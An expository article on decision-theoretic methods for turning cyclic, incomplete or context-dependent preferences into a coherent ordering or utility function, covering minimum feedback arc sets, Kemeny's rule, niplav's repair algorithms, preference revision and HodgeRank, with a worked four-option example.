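# Formal procedures for turning inconsistent preferences into a coherent ordering or utility function

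## What makes preferences inconsistent, and what a repair has to deliver

Economists and decision theorists commonly describe an agent by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to options the agent likes better. This replaces a very long list of comparisons with one number per option. A utility function can represent only preferences with a certain structure, and the preferences that people report or show in their choices often lack it. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, leave some pairs of options unranked, or change their preferences when a question is reworded. Researchers in economics, order theory, decision analysis and, more recently, artificial intelligence have proposed formal procedures that take such inconsistent or incomplete preferences and return one or more consistent orderings or utility functions.

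### Preferences, utilities and the four axioms

An agent's preference relation is the set of statements "x is at least as good as y" that hold for that agent. The agent strictly prefers x to y when x is at least as good as y but not the reverse, and is indifferent when each is at least as good as the other. A relation is complete if, in every pair of options, at least one is at least as good as the other. It is transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is at least as good as z.

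For a finite set of options, a utility function that reproduces the preference relation exists exactly when the relation is complete and transitive (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Decision Theory*, 2015). The options can then be ranked from worst to best, with ties where the agent is indifferent, and any numbers that follow this ranking will work. The numbers represent only the order, so their averages can't be used to rank gambles. For example, an even gamble between options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while one between options numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Renumbering the top option from 5 to 10 keeps the order the same but gives the second gamble the higher average.

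To get numbers that one can meaningfully average, the theory brings in lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose someone likes Cardiff better than Bangkok and Bangkok better than Amsterdam as a holiday, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok gets 3/4. This presumes that the person values a lottery by its expected utility, the sum of the prizes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences over lotteries justify that presumption. They need to satisfy four axioms:

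- Completeness: of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, there is some probability p such that the agent is indifferent between M and a lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise.
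- Independence: L is at least as good as M exactly when, for any N and any probability p above zero, "L with probability p, otherwise N" is at least as good as "M with probability p, otherwise N".

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function on the outcomes represents them, meaning that one lottery is preferred to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The function is unique except that it can be multiplied by any positive number and have any constant added. The three holidays could equally get utilities of 1, 4 and 5, since Bangkok would still be three quarters of the way from the worst to the best. Two people's utilities are therefore not comparable without further assumptions. For the purposes of repair, preferences are coherent when a single utility function represents them, which for preferences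 over lotteries means that the four axioms hold.

Every axiom can be disputed. Many people think no probability of death, however small, is worth accepting for $10, which would violate continuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill. Completeness faces more serious objections, and whether incomplete preferences need completing is a separate question.

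### Four ways of failing

The simplest inconsistency is a cycle. In an example from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), an academic in 1955 can have a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers full to associate, and associate to assistant, because each time she gains prestige for only slightly less money. But she prefers assistant to full, because the difference in pay between those two is large. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give the full professorship a higher number than the associate one, the associate one a higher number than the assistant one, and the assistant one a higher number than the full one.

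A gap is a failure of completeness. Someone may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. This differs from indifference, which is the view that the options are equally good. A small improvement to one option usually reveals the difference. If I am indifferent between two jobs, an extra $10 a year on one makes me prefer it, but if I cannot compare them, the $10 probably won't give me a preference. People who have to choose will pick something even when they cannot compare the options, so an analyst who equates preference with choice will never observe a gap.

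Preferences can also change with the context. A diner who picks soup when the menu offers soup and salad, but salad when it also offers steak, has no fixed ranking of soup and salad. Wording has similar effects. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Decision Theory* lists as a basic principle that the evaluation of an act should not depend on how its consequences are described. It adds that people often violate this principle, and illustrates this with a case that begins with a gift of $300. The recipient then chooses between a further $100 for certain and an even chance of a further $200 or nothing. The same choice can be described as a gift of $500 followed by a choice between giving back $100 and an even chance of giving back $200 or nothing. Under either description, the choice is between $400 for certain and an even chance of $300 or $500. A person who takes the certain sum under one description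 and the gamble under the other has ranked the same two prospects in opposite ways.

Some contextual failures can be resolved by treating the options as different. Salad when steak was available, for example, may be a different option from salad. The philosopher John Broome argues roughly that if the context changes how the agent sees an option, the description of the option should include the context. This approach needs a limit, because otherwise it could explain away every failure and no behaviour would count as inconsistent. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only if a rational agent may care about the difference.

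The last failure concerns lotteries only. The French economist Maurice Allais published it in 1953 as a pair of choices with prizes in francs. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| L2 | nothing | 500 million | 100 million |
| L3 | 100 million | 100 million | nothing |
| L4 | nothing | 500 million | nothing |

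Many people prefer L1 to L2, since L1 makes them rich for certain, and also prefer L4 to L3, since both will probably pay nothing and L4 has the much bigger prize. Each preference looks sensible, but together they violate independence. L1 and L2 pay the same as each other on tickets 12–100, as do L3 and L4, so under independence those shared payoffs should not affect either choice. Without the last column, L1 is identical to L3 and L2 to L4, so anyone who prefers L1 to L2 should prefer L3 to L4.

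The same contradiction appears in the arithmetic. If u(100), u(500) and u(0) are the utilities of the prizes, preferring L1 to L2 means that u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0). Subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides gives 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0). Preferring L4 to L3 gives the reverse inequality by a similar subtraction, so no amount of risk aversion in the utility function can accommodate both preferences.

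### The money pump

The usual reason for repairing such preferences is that an agent who has them can end up paying for nothing. In Gustafsson's story, the academic starts with the full professorship, and a corrupt dean charges her $20 to swap it for the assistant post, $20 to swap that for the associate post, and $20 to swap that for the full professorship. She wanted each trade, but she ends up where she started, $60 poorer. If she knows the whole sequence in advance, she can avoid this by stopping after the first trade, so Gustafsson gives another version that works even if she plans ahead. The dean first offers to let her keep the full professorship for a small fee. If she refuses, he will offer the associate post, and if she refuses that, the assistant post. If she refuses everything, she keeps the full professorship for free. She can predict that she would accept the assistant post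 at the last step, and would therefore take the associate post at the middle step. She prefers the full professorship minus a small fee to the associate post, so she pays the fee. How much this proves is disputed. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic argument covers only cycles of strict preference and not other breaches of transitivity, such as being indifferent between x and y and between y and z while preferring z to x. Gustafsson uses further principles to extend the argument to completeness, transitivity and independence, and for continuity he claims only something close to a money pump. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* objects to the common shortcut of citing Dutch book arguments, which show that people with incoherent degrees of belief will accept bets that lose for certain, but place no constraint on preferences.

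### An example with four options

A small set of data makes it possible to compare repairs. An agent has compared four options, A, B, C and D, two at a time, and has given each preference a strength:

| Preferred option | Other option | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1 |
| A | C | 1 |
| B | C | 1 |
| B | D | 2 |
| C | D | 2 |
| D | A | 5 |

The strengths might be sums the agent would pay to swap one option for the other. All six pairs appear, so there are no gaps. There are three cycles: A over B over D over A; A over C over D over A; and A over B over C over D over A. All three include the preference for D over A, and the other five comparisons give the ordering A, B, C, D. The preference for D over A is also by far the strongest in the table, which is why procedures differ on whether to discard it.

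The strengths are also inconsistent in a way that does not involve cycles. The agent reports that A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 1. If strengths were differences in utility, A should beat C by 2. The options can still be ordered A, B, C, but no utilities reproduce the reported strengths exactly.

### The general form of a repair

*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer niplav, represents preferences among options without risk as a graph. Each option is a point, and an arrow runs from the preferred option to the other. Two arrows in opposite directions mean indifference, and no arrow means a gap in the preferences. The essay defines a repair of such preferences as a function that takes an inconsistent graph and returns a set of consistent ones. This definition generalises well beyond graphs, and anyone who designs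 such a function has to decide four things.

One question is how to represent the inconsistent preferences. A graph needs weighted arrows to keep the preference strengths in the example. Even with weights, a graph whose nodes are only the prizes can't represent the Allais pattern, because the conflict is between preferences over lotteries, which are mixtures of prizes. An arbitrary relation over all lotteries could represent it, but such a relation can be uncountably large, and niplav found no procedure for repairing one.

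The designer also has to choose which outputs to allow: strict orderings, orderings with ties, utility functions, or several orderings at once. If only strict orderings are allowed, the procedure will assign a preference between two options even when the agent is indifferent between them.

It seems reasonable that a repair should leave consistent preferences alone and otherwise change the input as little as possible, but there are several ways to measure the size of a change. niplav counts the arrows that one must add or remove, so reversing an arrow counts as two changes. One could instead add up the strengths of the overruled comparisons, or the squared differences between reported and fitted strengths. In the example, the preference for D over A is one of six arrows but accounts for 5 of the 12 units of strength.

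Several outputs may be equally close to the input. In the extreme case, where an agent has no preferences among four options, all 24 strict orderings are equally close because each adds six pairwise preferences. The procedure can return all the closest orderings, return a single ordering that allows ties between options, or apply a second rule, such as a vote in which each of the closest orderings counts as one ballot.

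### Noise or real conflict

These decisions depend on how one interprets the contradictions. On one interpretation, the agent has a coherent ordering and the contradictions are noise from slips of attention, misread questions, or near-ties judged the wrong way. Repair then means estimating the true ordering, and more comparisons should help. niplav mentions one attempt, by Kirchner (2022), in which a neural network reconstructed the ordering even when 10% of the comparisons were random. On the other interpretation, the agent's considerations really conflict. The academic with the three job offers would presumably give the same answers every time, so asking her again would only confirm the cycle. A repair then has to set a weight for prestige relative to pay, or return more than one ordering and leave the decision to her.

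In the Allais experiments, it can be hard to tell which reading applies. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the pattern "a fragile empirical finding". It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when experimenters present the lotteries as plain probability distributions. It tends to reverse when the risky lotteries split the probability equally between the lowest and highest prizes. In one low-payoff laboratory experiment the paper cites, only 4 of 79 subjects violated expected utility in either direction when the payoffs were hypothetical, and 6 of 74 when they were real, so few that the violations could easily be slips.

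Other results could not be slips, or at least not simple ones. If people had coherent preferences and slipped equally often on both questions, the Allais pattern and its mirror image (L2 over L1 together with L3 over L4) would be about equally common. But among the 75 subjects in Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 version, 58.7% showed the Allais pattern and nobody showed the mirror image. Slips alone could produce this result only if people answered one of the two questions wrongly more often than not.

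Allais did not consider the pattern an error. According to Mongin's *The Allais Paradox* (2018), he proposed it as a normative argument about "the rational man", not as a claim about how real people behave. If he was right, a procedure that finds the nearest expected-utility preferences damages the preferences it is supposed to repair, though the same procedure may be a reasonable correction if the pattern is a systematic bias. We can't tell which is the case from the choices alone, because any action is equally compatible with a preference for that action and with a systematic bias towards it, as Mindermann and Armstrong argued in a 2018 result cited by niplav.

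## Breaking cycles by changing as few comparisons as possible

Removing any one comparison from a cycle breaks it, so the most direct repair tries to eliminate every cycle by discarding as few comparisons as possible. In a preference graph, a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles is called a feedback arc set. A minimum feedback arc set has the fewest arrows or, if the arrows are weighted, the smallest total weight.

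In the four-option example, removing the arrow from D to A breaks all three cycles. Removing any other single arrow would leave at least one cycle, because the cycles A over B over D over A and A over C over D over A share only the arrow from D to A. The remaining ordering, A, B, C, D, puts A above D, so the repair has in effect reversed the preference for D over A.

In any tournament, a graph with exactly one arrow between every two options, reversing the smallest possible set of arrows whose removal breaks every cycle produces a complete ordering. After the removal, the remaining arrows all point down some ordering. If a removed arrow also pointed down that ordering, it could have been kept, and the set would not have been the smallest. So all the removed arrows point up, and reversing them makes every arrow agree with the ordering. Finding the ordering that reverses the fewest arrows of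 a tournament is called Slater's problem. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) proves a result which implies that such a repair reverses only arrows that lie on a cycle of three. In the example, the preference for B over C lies only on a cycle through all four options, so the repair does not reverse it.

### Counting comparisons or counting strength

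Slater's problem ignores how strong the preferences are. If the cost of overruling a comparison is its strength, reversing D over A costs 5, while reversing both A over B and A over C costs only 2. That second repair leaves A with no arrows pointing away from it, which also breaks every cycle, and the ordering becomes B, C, D, A. Four of the 24 possible orderings compare as follows:

| Ordering | Overruled preferences | Number | Total strength |
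|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | D over A | 1 | 5 |
| B, C, D, A | A over B, A over C | 2 | 2 |
| B, D, A, C | A over B, C over D | 2 | 3 |
| D, A, B, C | B over D, C over D | 2 | 4 |

Each rule has a unique best ordering here, but one ranks A first and the other ranks it last. The weighted rule keeps the preference for D over A, and so ranks A last, as long as the strength of that preference exceeds 2, the combined strength of A over B and A over C. If the strength is below 2, the weighted rule ranks A first.

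The answer also depends on the scale of the strengths. If the analyst replaced every strength by its square root, D over A would weigh about 2.24 and the answer would stay the same. With cube roots it would weigh about 1.71, and the answer would change to A, B, C, D. Both transformations leave the strengths in the same order, so the weighted rule needs strengths that one can meaningfully add, not just rank.

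### Kemeny's rule and random error

The weighted rule is better known from voting theory, where John Kemeny introduced it in 1959. Kemeny's rule takes several rankings and finds the ranking with the least total disagreement with them. The disagreement between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently (the Kendall tau distance). The input rankings usually come from voters, but for a single agent they could come from separate criteria or from asking the same person on different days.

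Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, explains why minimizing total disagreement with the voters amounts to finding a lightest feedback arc set. On each pair, the output ranking disagrees with either the minority or the majority of voters. Disagreeing with the majority instead of the minority increases the total by the majority's margin. The total disagreement is therefore a fixed amount plus the margins of the majorities that the output overrules.

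Suppose three criteria rank flats X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two criteria to one. Any ordering disagrees with at least one criterion on each of the three pairs, which gives a fixed amount of 3. It must also overrule at least one majority, which adds that majority's margin of 1, so the lowest possible total is 4. All three original rankings reach this total, so Kemeny's rule can't choose between them.

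The rule also has a statistical justification if contradictions are noise. Suppose the agent has a true strict ordering and answers each question correctly with probability 3/4, independently of the other questions. An answer is then three times as probable under an ordering that agrees with it as under one that contradicts it, so the most likely ordering is the one that contradicts the fewest answers. With one answer per pair in the four-option example, the data are three times as probable under A, B, C, D, which contradicts one answer, as under B, C, D, A, which contradicts two. If the strengths are instead net counts of repeated answers, so that the agent chose D over A five more times than A over D, the data are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as probable under B, C, D, A as under A, B, C, D.

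The same argument works for whole rankings. In the Mallows model, each pair that a ranking orders differently from the true ranking lowers its probability by a fixed factor, so Kemeny's rule gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of the true ranking. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) uses this equivalence to extend its results to the Mallows model.

This justification assumes that answers are independent and that every pair has the same error rate. But a willingness to pay 5 to swap A for D is not the same as five independent answers, and a person asked the same question five times may remember what she said. People also presumably mix up nearly equal options more often than options that are far apart.

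Choromanski (2015), in *Learning how to rank from heavily perturbed statistics*, describes a case where it is badly wrong to assume a single error rate for all comparisons. Users may compare cars with cars and films with films quite reliably, while comparisons between cars and films are few and close to random. An ordering that reverses as few comparisons as possible across all the options will partly fit the noise. His algorithm first sorts the options into groups whose internal comparisons are nearly consistent, and ranks only within each group. It answers at random for pairs from different groups.

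### Two algorithms for graphs with gaps

Slater's problem assumes that the agent has compared every pair and is never indifferent. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, which niplav published independently and without peer review, drops both assumptions and gives two algorithms that work on any directed graph.

The first procedure represents every strict ordering of the options as a graph, with an arrow from each option to every option below it. For each ordering, it counts the arrows that must be added to or removed from the agent's graph to match the ordering's graph. It keeps every ordering with the lowest count.

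The second algorithm works in stages:

1. Find every minimum feedback arc set of the agent's graph.
2. For each of them, make a copy of the graph without those arrows. Every copy is free of cycles.
3. List every strict ordering compatible with each copy. To build one, pick an option that no arrow points to, put it first, delete it from the graph, and repeat with what is left. Wherever there are several such options, each choice leads to a different ordering.
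4. Return all the orderings found.

The two algorithms always return the same set. The proof uses the fact that every strict ordering of n options has the same number of arrows, n(n − 1)/2. If the agent's graph has m arrows and the repair removes r of them and adds a, then m − r + a = n(n − 1)/2. The total number of edits, r + a, is therefore 2r + n(n − 1)/2 − m. Since n and m are fixed, minimizing edits means minimizing removals. The removed arrows must form a feedback arc set, because adding arrows never breaks a cycle, so the closest orderings are exactly those that remove a minimum feedback arc set. In the four-option example, n(n − 1)/2 and m are both 6 and r is 1, so the repair takes two edits, which together reverse the preference for D over A.

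These algorithms therefore treat gaps and indifference alike. Every strict ordering removes one arrow from an indifferent pair and adds one to a gap, so in both cases either direction requires one change. If an agent finds four options equally good, the algorithms return all 24 strict orderings, just as they do when the agent can't compare any of the options.

### How many repairs tie

Long lists of tied repairs are common. niplav's *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, an earlier draft of the same work, considers seven options with seven preferences: a over b, b over c, c over d, c over e, e over f, f over g, and g over b. The only cycle runs through b, c, e, f and g, and removing any one of its five preferences breaks it, yet the algorithm returns 49 orderings. Removing b over c leaves 29 compatible orderings, and removing any of the other four leaves between 4 and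 6. Most of the ambiguity arises because the agent has compared only 7 of the 21 pairs.

For the later essay, niplav generated every directed graph with up to five options and counted the closest orderings of each:

| Options | Graphs | Average number of closest orderings | Share of graphs with only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 512 | 2.6 | 28% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 4.9 | 16% |
| 5 | 33,554,432 | 9.4 | 10% |

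The average keeps rising in random samples of larger graphs, to about 18 for six options and 36 for seven. niplav conjectures that the average grows without limit but could not prove it.

These figures are weak evidence of how ambiguous real people's preferences are. The enumeration gives every graph equal weight, so in half of all pairs the agent is either indifferent or has no view. Someone who answered every question with a strict preference would face far fewer ties. The number of tied repairs also grows more slowly than the number of possible orderings, from 2.6 out of 6 with three options to 9.4 out of 120 with five.

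The ties are awkward because the tied orderings can contradict each other, with one placing x above y and another placing y above x. Atkinson, Ganz and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *The Strong Maximum Circulation Algorithm* by treating every cycle as a tie. They count strengths as votes and cancel votes around cycles until no cycles remain, cancelling as many votes as possible in total. In the four-option example, the method removes one vote from each arrow of the cycle A over B over C over D over A, and one from each arrow of A over C over D over A. This uses up both arrows leading away from A and leaves only B over D, with strength 2, and D over A, with strength 3. The result is B, D, A, with C unranked.

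If several cancellations tie for the largest total, the method picks one that leaves as many arrows as possible. Atkinson and colleagues prove that the resulting partial ordering is always unique and that an efficient network-flow algorithm finds it. But the method discards a lot of information. In the example, it cancels 7 of the 12 units of strength, whereas the lightest reversal overrules 2. It also leaves C unranked, even though the agent compared C with every other option.

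Merely allowing ties in the output of Kemeny's rule does not have the same effect. *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties* (Kawashima and Sukegawa, 2026) studies a version of the rule in which tying two options that the agent ranked strictly counts as half a reversal. For a cycle of three equally strong preferences, tying all three options would count as one and a half reversals. Three strict orderings need only one reversal each, so the rule still picks a strict ordering but doesn't determine which of the three.

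### Which consistent parts survive

People with inconsistent preferences are often consistent about some things. Someone might rank all fruit without contradiction, and all dairy products too, but have cyclic preferences over foods in general. One might want a repair to respect the consistent rankings. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* formalizes this using maximal consistent subsets. A set of options is a maximal consistent subset if the agent's preferences strictly order it, but would no longer do so if any other option were added. For each such subset, the procedure must return at least one repair that preserves its ordering.

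The four-option example has three maximal consistent subsets: A, B, C; B, C, D; and the pair A and D. Minimizing the number of reversed comparisons gives only the ordering A, B, C, D, which reverses the preference between A and D. Minimizing the total strength of the reversed comparisons gives B, C, D, A, which moves A below B and C. Neither rule meets the requirement, but a procedure that returned both orderings would.

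The essay proves that no procedure can always meet the requirement while keeping the number of orderings it returns below a fixed power of the number of options (a polynomial bound). The proof stacks k separate cycles of three options so that every option in a higher cycle beats every option in a lower one. A maximal consistent subset contains exactly two options from each cycle, joined by one of that cycle's three arrows, so there are 3^k of these subsets. A strict ordering can agree with at most two of the three arrows in a cycle, so it preserves at most 2^k subsets. Preserving all of them therefore takes at least (3/2)^k orderings, which means at least 58 for 30 options and at least 3,326 for 60.

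The theorem is about explicit lists. In the stacked graph, the whole family of subsets has a short description, "pick one arrow from each cycle", and the repairs may have a similar one. niplav suspects that some other graphs have no such short description, but did not find an example.

A weaker guarantee does hold. If every option in one group beats every option outside it, all the closest orderings keep that group on top. Kawashima and Sukegawa describe an equivalent property, which voting theorists call the extended Condorcet criterion, for the weighted rule. In the stacked graph, this guarantee fixes the order of the levels and leaves only the order within each cycle open. It doesn't narrow the choice in the four-option example, because the cycle runs through all four options and so no group dominates the rest.

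### How hard the search is

Checking every ordering quickly becomes impractical, since 10 options have 3.6 million orderings and 20 have about 2.4 × 10^18. Finding a minimum feedback arc set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. In 2006, Noga Alon and Vincent Conitzer each published a proof that the problem is also NP-hard for tournaments, which had been an open question since 1992. Finding even one of niplav's closest orderings is at least as hard, since any method for doing so would also solve Slater's problem.

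Finding a best ranking under Kemeny's rule is NP-hard even with only three input rankings, as Peters and Madarasi independently proved in July 2026. So an agent who ranks options by price, quality and durability, and wants the best compromise between the three rankings, faces a hard problem in the worst case. With two rankings the problem is easy, because either of them is a best answer. Earlier proofs had shown hardness for every even number of rankings from four upwards (in 2001) and every odd number from seven (in 2019), and the result for three also settles the case of five. OpenAI's model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the construction behind Peters's proof, which Peters then simplified with the help of AI models and checked in the proof assistant Lean.

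Madarasi also showed that deciding whether a given ordering is optimal is coNP-complete, so there is probably no short proof of optimality that an analyst could verify in every case. The hard cases all involve fairly narrow majorities, because if more than two thirds of the rankings agree on every pair, there are no cycles and the majority preferences are the answer. Each ranking can agree with at most two of the three arrows in a cycle of three, so the three arrows can't each match more than two thirds of the rankings.

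For one person's preferences, worst-case hardness is less of an obstacle than it sounds. The total weight of the arrows an ordering reverses is the total for the ordering without its last option, plus the weight of the arrows from that option to the others. An algorithm can therefore work up from small sets of options to large ones, storing only the lowest total for each set. With 20 options there are about a million sets, which a computer handles easily. Comparing 20 options in pairs takes 190 questions, so the person may well tire of answering before the computation becomes too large. Listing all the tied repairs can be much harder, since n options can have as many as n! of them.

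Larger problems need approximate methods. Choromanski describes a fast randomised method for tournaments that works like the sorting algorithm quicksort. It picks an option at random, puts everything that beats it above and everything it beats below, and then does the same within each part. In the four-option example, starting with B or C gives A, B, C, D, with one reversal. Starting with A gives D, A, B, C, and starting with D gives B, C, D, A, each with two reversals. The average is 1.5 reversals, compared with a minimum of 1. In any tournament, the expected number is at most three times the minimum.

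This guarantee depends on having an arrow between every two options. Any tournament with a cycle has a cycle of three, so checking every set of three options is enough to detect a contradiction, whereas a graph with missing arrows can have a long cycle and no short ones. For general graphs, the classic guarantee, published by Even, Naor, Schieber and Sudan in 1998, is a factor that grows roughly as log n times log log n, where n is the number of options. Filling in someone's missing comparisons can therefore make a near-optimal repair easier to find, as well as reducing the number of ties. HodgeRank avoids the search by fitting one score per option with least squares, but it minimises squared error rather than the number of changed comparisons.

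### When a new preference overrides old ones

The procedures so far treat all comparisons as equally open to revision, except for differences in strength. But sometimes one comparison has priority, for example because it expresses a moral commitment or corrects an earlier guess. Haret and Wallner study such cases in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*. In their example, a streaming service believes a user ranks an arthouse film above a biopic and the biopic above a comedy. The user then says she prefers the comedy to the arthouse film. The service has to accept this while keeping as much of the old ranking as it can.

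Three orderings put the comedy above the arthouse film. Two of them, comedy–arthouse–biopic and biopic–comedy–arthouse, each differ from the old ranking on two pairs. The third, comedy–biopic–arthouse, differs on all three, so minimising the distance leaves the first two. These agree only that the comedy beats the arthouse film, which is also true of the third ordering, so no set of pairwise statements describes exactly these two. Haret and Wallner prove that the same problem arises for any measure of distance that meets four mild conditions, such as being symmetric and not depending on what the options are called.

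To get a single ordering every time, the procedure also uses a ranking of the old comparisons by how reluctantly the agent would give them up. The ranking covers only comparisons between neighbours in the old ordering, since the others follow from those. The procedure starts with the new preference and every old comparison that forms no cycle with it. It then goes through the neighbouring comparisons from the most firmly held to the least, adding each one unless it would create a cycle. If the user holds arthouse over biopic more firmly than biopic over comedy, the result is comedy, arthouse, biopic.

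Haret and Wallner also prove a converse. They set out four axioms for a revision procedure that always returns one ordering:

- The result follows from the new preferences together with some of the old comparisons.
- If the new preferences contradict each other, the old ordering stands.
- Rewording the same preferences makes no difference.
- Revising by one preference and then adding a second that is compatible with the result is the same as revising by both at once.

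Any procedure that satisfies all four conditions behaves as if it were following some ranking of the neighbouring comparisons. So if such a procedure always gives a single answer, it uses preferences about preferences, even if the agent never stated any.

In the four-option example, the result depends heavily on that ranking. Suppose the agent started with the ordering A, B, C, D and then adopted the preference for D over A as binding. Every old comparison is now part of a conflict, and the agent has to give up one of the neighbouring comparisons A over B, B over C and C over D. Giving up A over B leads to B, C, D, A, the same ordering as the weighted rule. Giving up C over D leads to D, A, B, C. Giving up B over C leads to C, D, A, B, which reverses four of the old comparisons when reversing three would have been enough, so this procedure doesn't always return one of the closest orderings.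 C over D has strength 2 in the table, which is a reason to keep it, but A over B and B over C both have strength 1, so the agent would have to say which of them matters more.

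## Fitting one score per option to pairwise comparisons

An ordering doesn't show how much better one option is than another, and finding the best ordering can take an enormous search. Another way to repair inconsistent preferences is to give each option a score, so that the differences between scores match the stated strengths of preference as closely as possible. The scores then serve as the utility function.

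### Least squares

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, proposed the method now known as HodgeRank. Write Y(i,j) for the strength with which the agent prefers i to j, with a minus sign if the agent prefers j. HodgeRank finds the scores s that minimise the following sum over all pairs the agent has compared:

Σ w(i,j) × (s(i) − s(j) − Y(i,j))²

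The weight w(i,j) might be the number of times the agent answered that question. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, so for every option i, adding up over the other options j,

Σ w(i,j) × (s(i) − s(j)) = Σ w(i,j) × Y(i,j).

This is a system of n linear equations, which a computer solves in time proportional to n³. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the fit, so by convention the scores sum to zero. If the comparisons fall into unconnected groups, such as fruit compared only with fruit and cheese only with cheese, a different constant can be added to each group's scores without changing the fit, so the scores don't rank fruit against cheese.

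If the agent has compared every pair and all weights are 1, the left side is n × s(i), so s(i) is the average of option i's row in the table of strengths, with its comparison with itself counted as zero. When the strengths come from complete ballots, these scores rank the options in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option n − 1 points for each first place, n − 2 for each second place, and so on.

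In the four-option example, B loses to A by 1, beats C by 1 and beats D by 2, so its score is 2/4 = 0.5. D gets 0.25, C gets 0 and A gets −0.75, which gives the ordering B, D, C, A.

| Preference | Reported strength | Fitted difference | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | −1.25 | 2.25 |
| A over C | 1 | −0.75 | 1.75 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B over D | 2 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| C over D | 2 | −0.25 | 2.25 |
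| D over A | 5 | 1 | 4 |

This ordering overrules three comparisons with a total strength of 4. Minimal editing by number of comparisons gives an ordering that overrules only one, and minimal editing by total strength gives another that overrules a total strength of only 2.

HodgeRank can change the ordering even when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y by 1, X to Z by 1, and Y to Z by 10. These preferences give the ordering X, Y, Z, but the scores are 3 for Y, 0.67 for X and −3.67 for Z, so Y comes first. If the strengths are reliable, this makes sense: Y beats Z by 10 and X beats Z by only 1, which suggests that Y is better than X by 9, and this outweighs the direct report that X is better by 1. If only the directions are reliable, HodgeRank has changed an ordering that was already coherent. Other scoring rules avoid this. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026)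 scores options by a random walk that moves from losing options to the ones that beat them, and its basic form always ranks an option first if it beats every other one.

### What the scores leave out

The squares of the reported strengths in the example add up to 36, and those of the fitted differences add up to 3.5, so the scores account for about 10% of the data. Scores fitted to random strengths would account for half on average, because with four options the scores have three degrees of freedom and the data have six. No single scale comes close to describing this agent, but the procedure still returns an ordering, as it would for consistent data.

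In the remaining 90%, the strengths in favour of each option add up to the same amount as those against it, so they form a flow that goes round in loops. Jiang and colleagues split this flow into a part that circulates in triangles and a part that circulates only in longer loops. Together with the part that comes from scores, this gives three components whose sums of squares add up to the total.

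The curl of a triangle, Y(i,j) + Y(j,k) + Y(k,i), measures the size of the circulation around it and is zero if the strengths are differences between scores. If the strengths are sums of money, the curl is what a trader gains per round from a money pump. An agent holding D would pay 2 to swap it for B, 1 to swap B for A, and 5 to swap A for D, a total of 8. The triangle A, B, C has no cycle, but its curl is 1. The agent would pay 1 to move from C to B and 1 to move from B to A, and if she accepts 1 to go back from A to C, the trader keeps 1. Jiang and colleagues apply the same idea to currency markets, where the strengths are logarithms of exchange rates and a non-zero curl is an opportunity for arbitrage. They found no such opportunity among seven major currencies.

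When every pair has been compared, the residual comes entirely from triangles. The residual for each pair is the sum of the curls of the triangles that contain it, divided by n. The pair D and A belongs to two triangles, each with a curl of 8, so its residual is (8 + 8)/4 = 4.

Loops of more than three options matter when some pairs have not been compared. Suppose the agent had never compared A with C or B with D. The remaining comparisons form a ring with no triangles, A over B over C over D over A, with a total strength of 9. Least squares subtracts 2.25 from the strength of each comparison, which gives scores of 1.125 for D, 0.875 for C, −0.375 for B and −1.625 for A. Dropping those two comparisons therefore moves B from first place to third.

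Jiang and colleagues suggest that circulation in triangles mostly affects options of similar rank. Gourmets may disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group. The scores would then be reliable for comparing the groups but not for comparing foods within a group. This rule of thumb fails in the four-option example, where all the circulation is in triangles but the scores reverse the preference between B and A, the two options furthest apart in the ranking.

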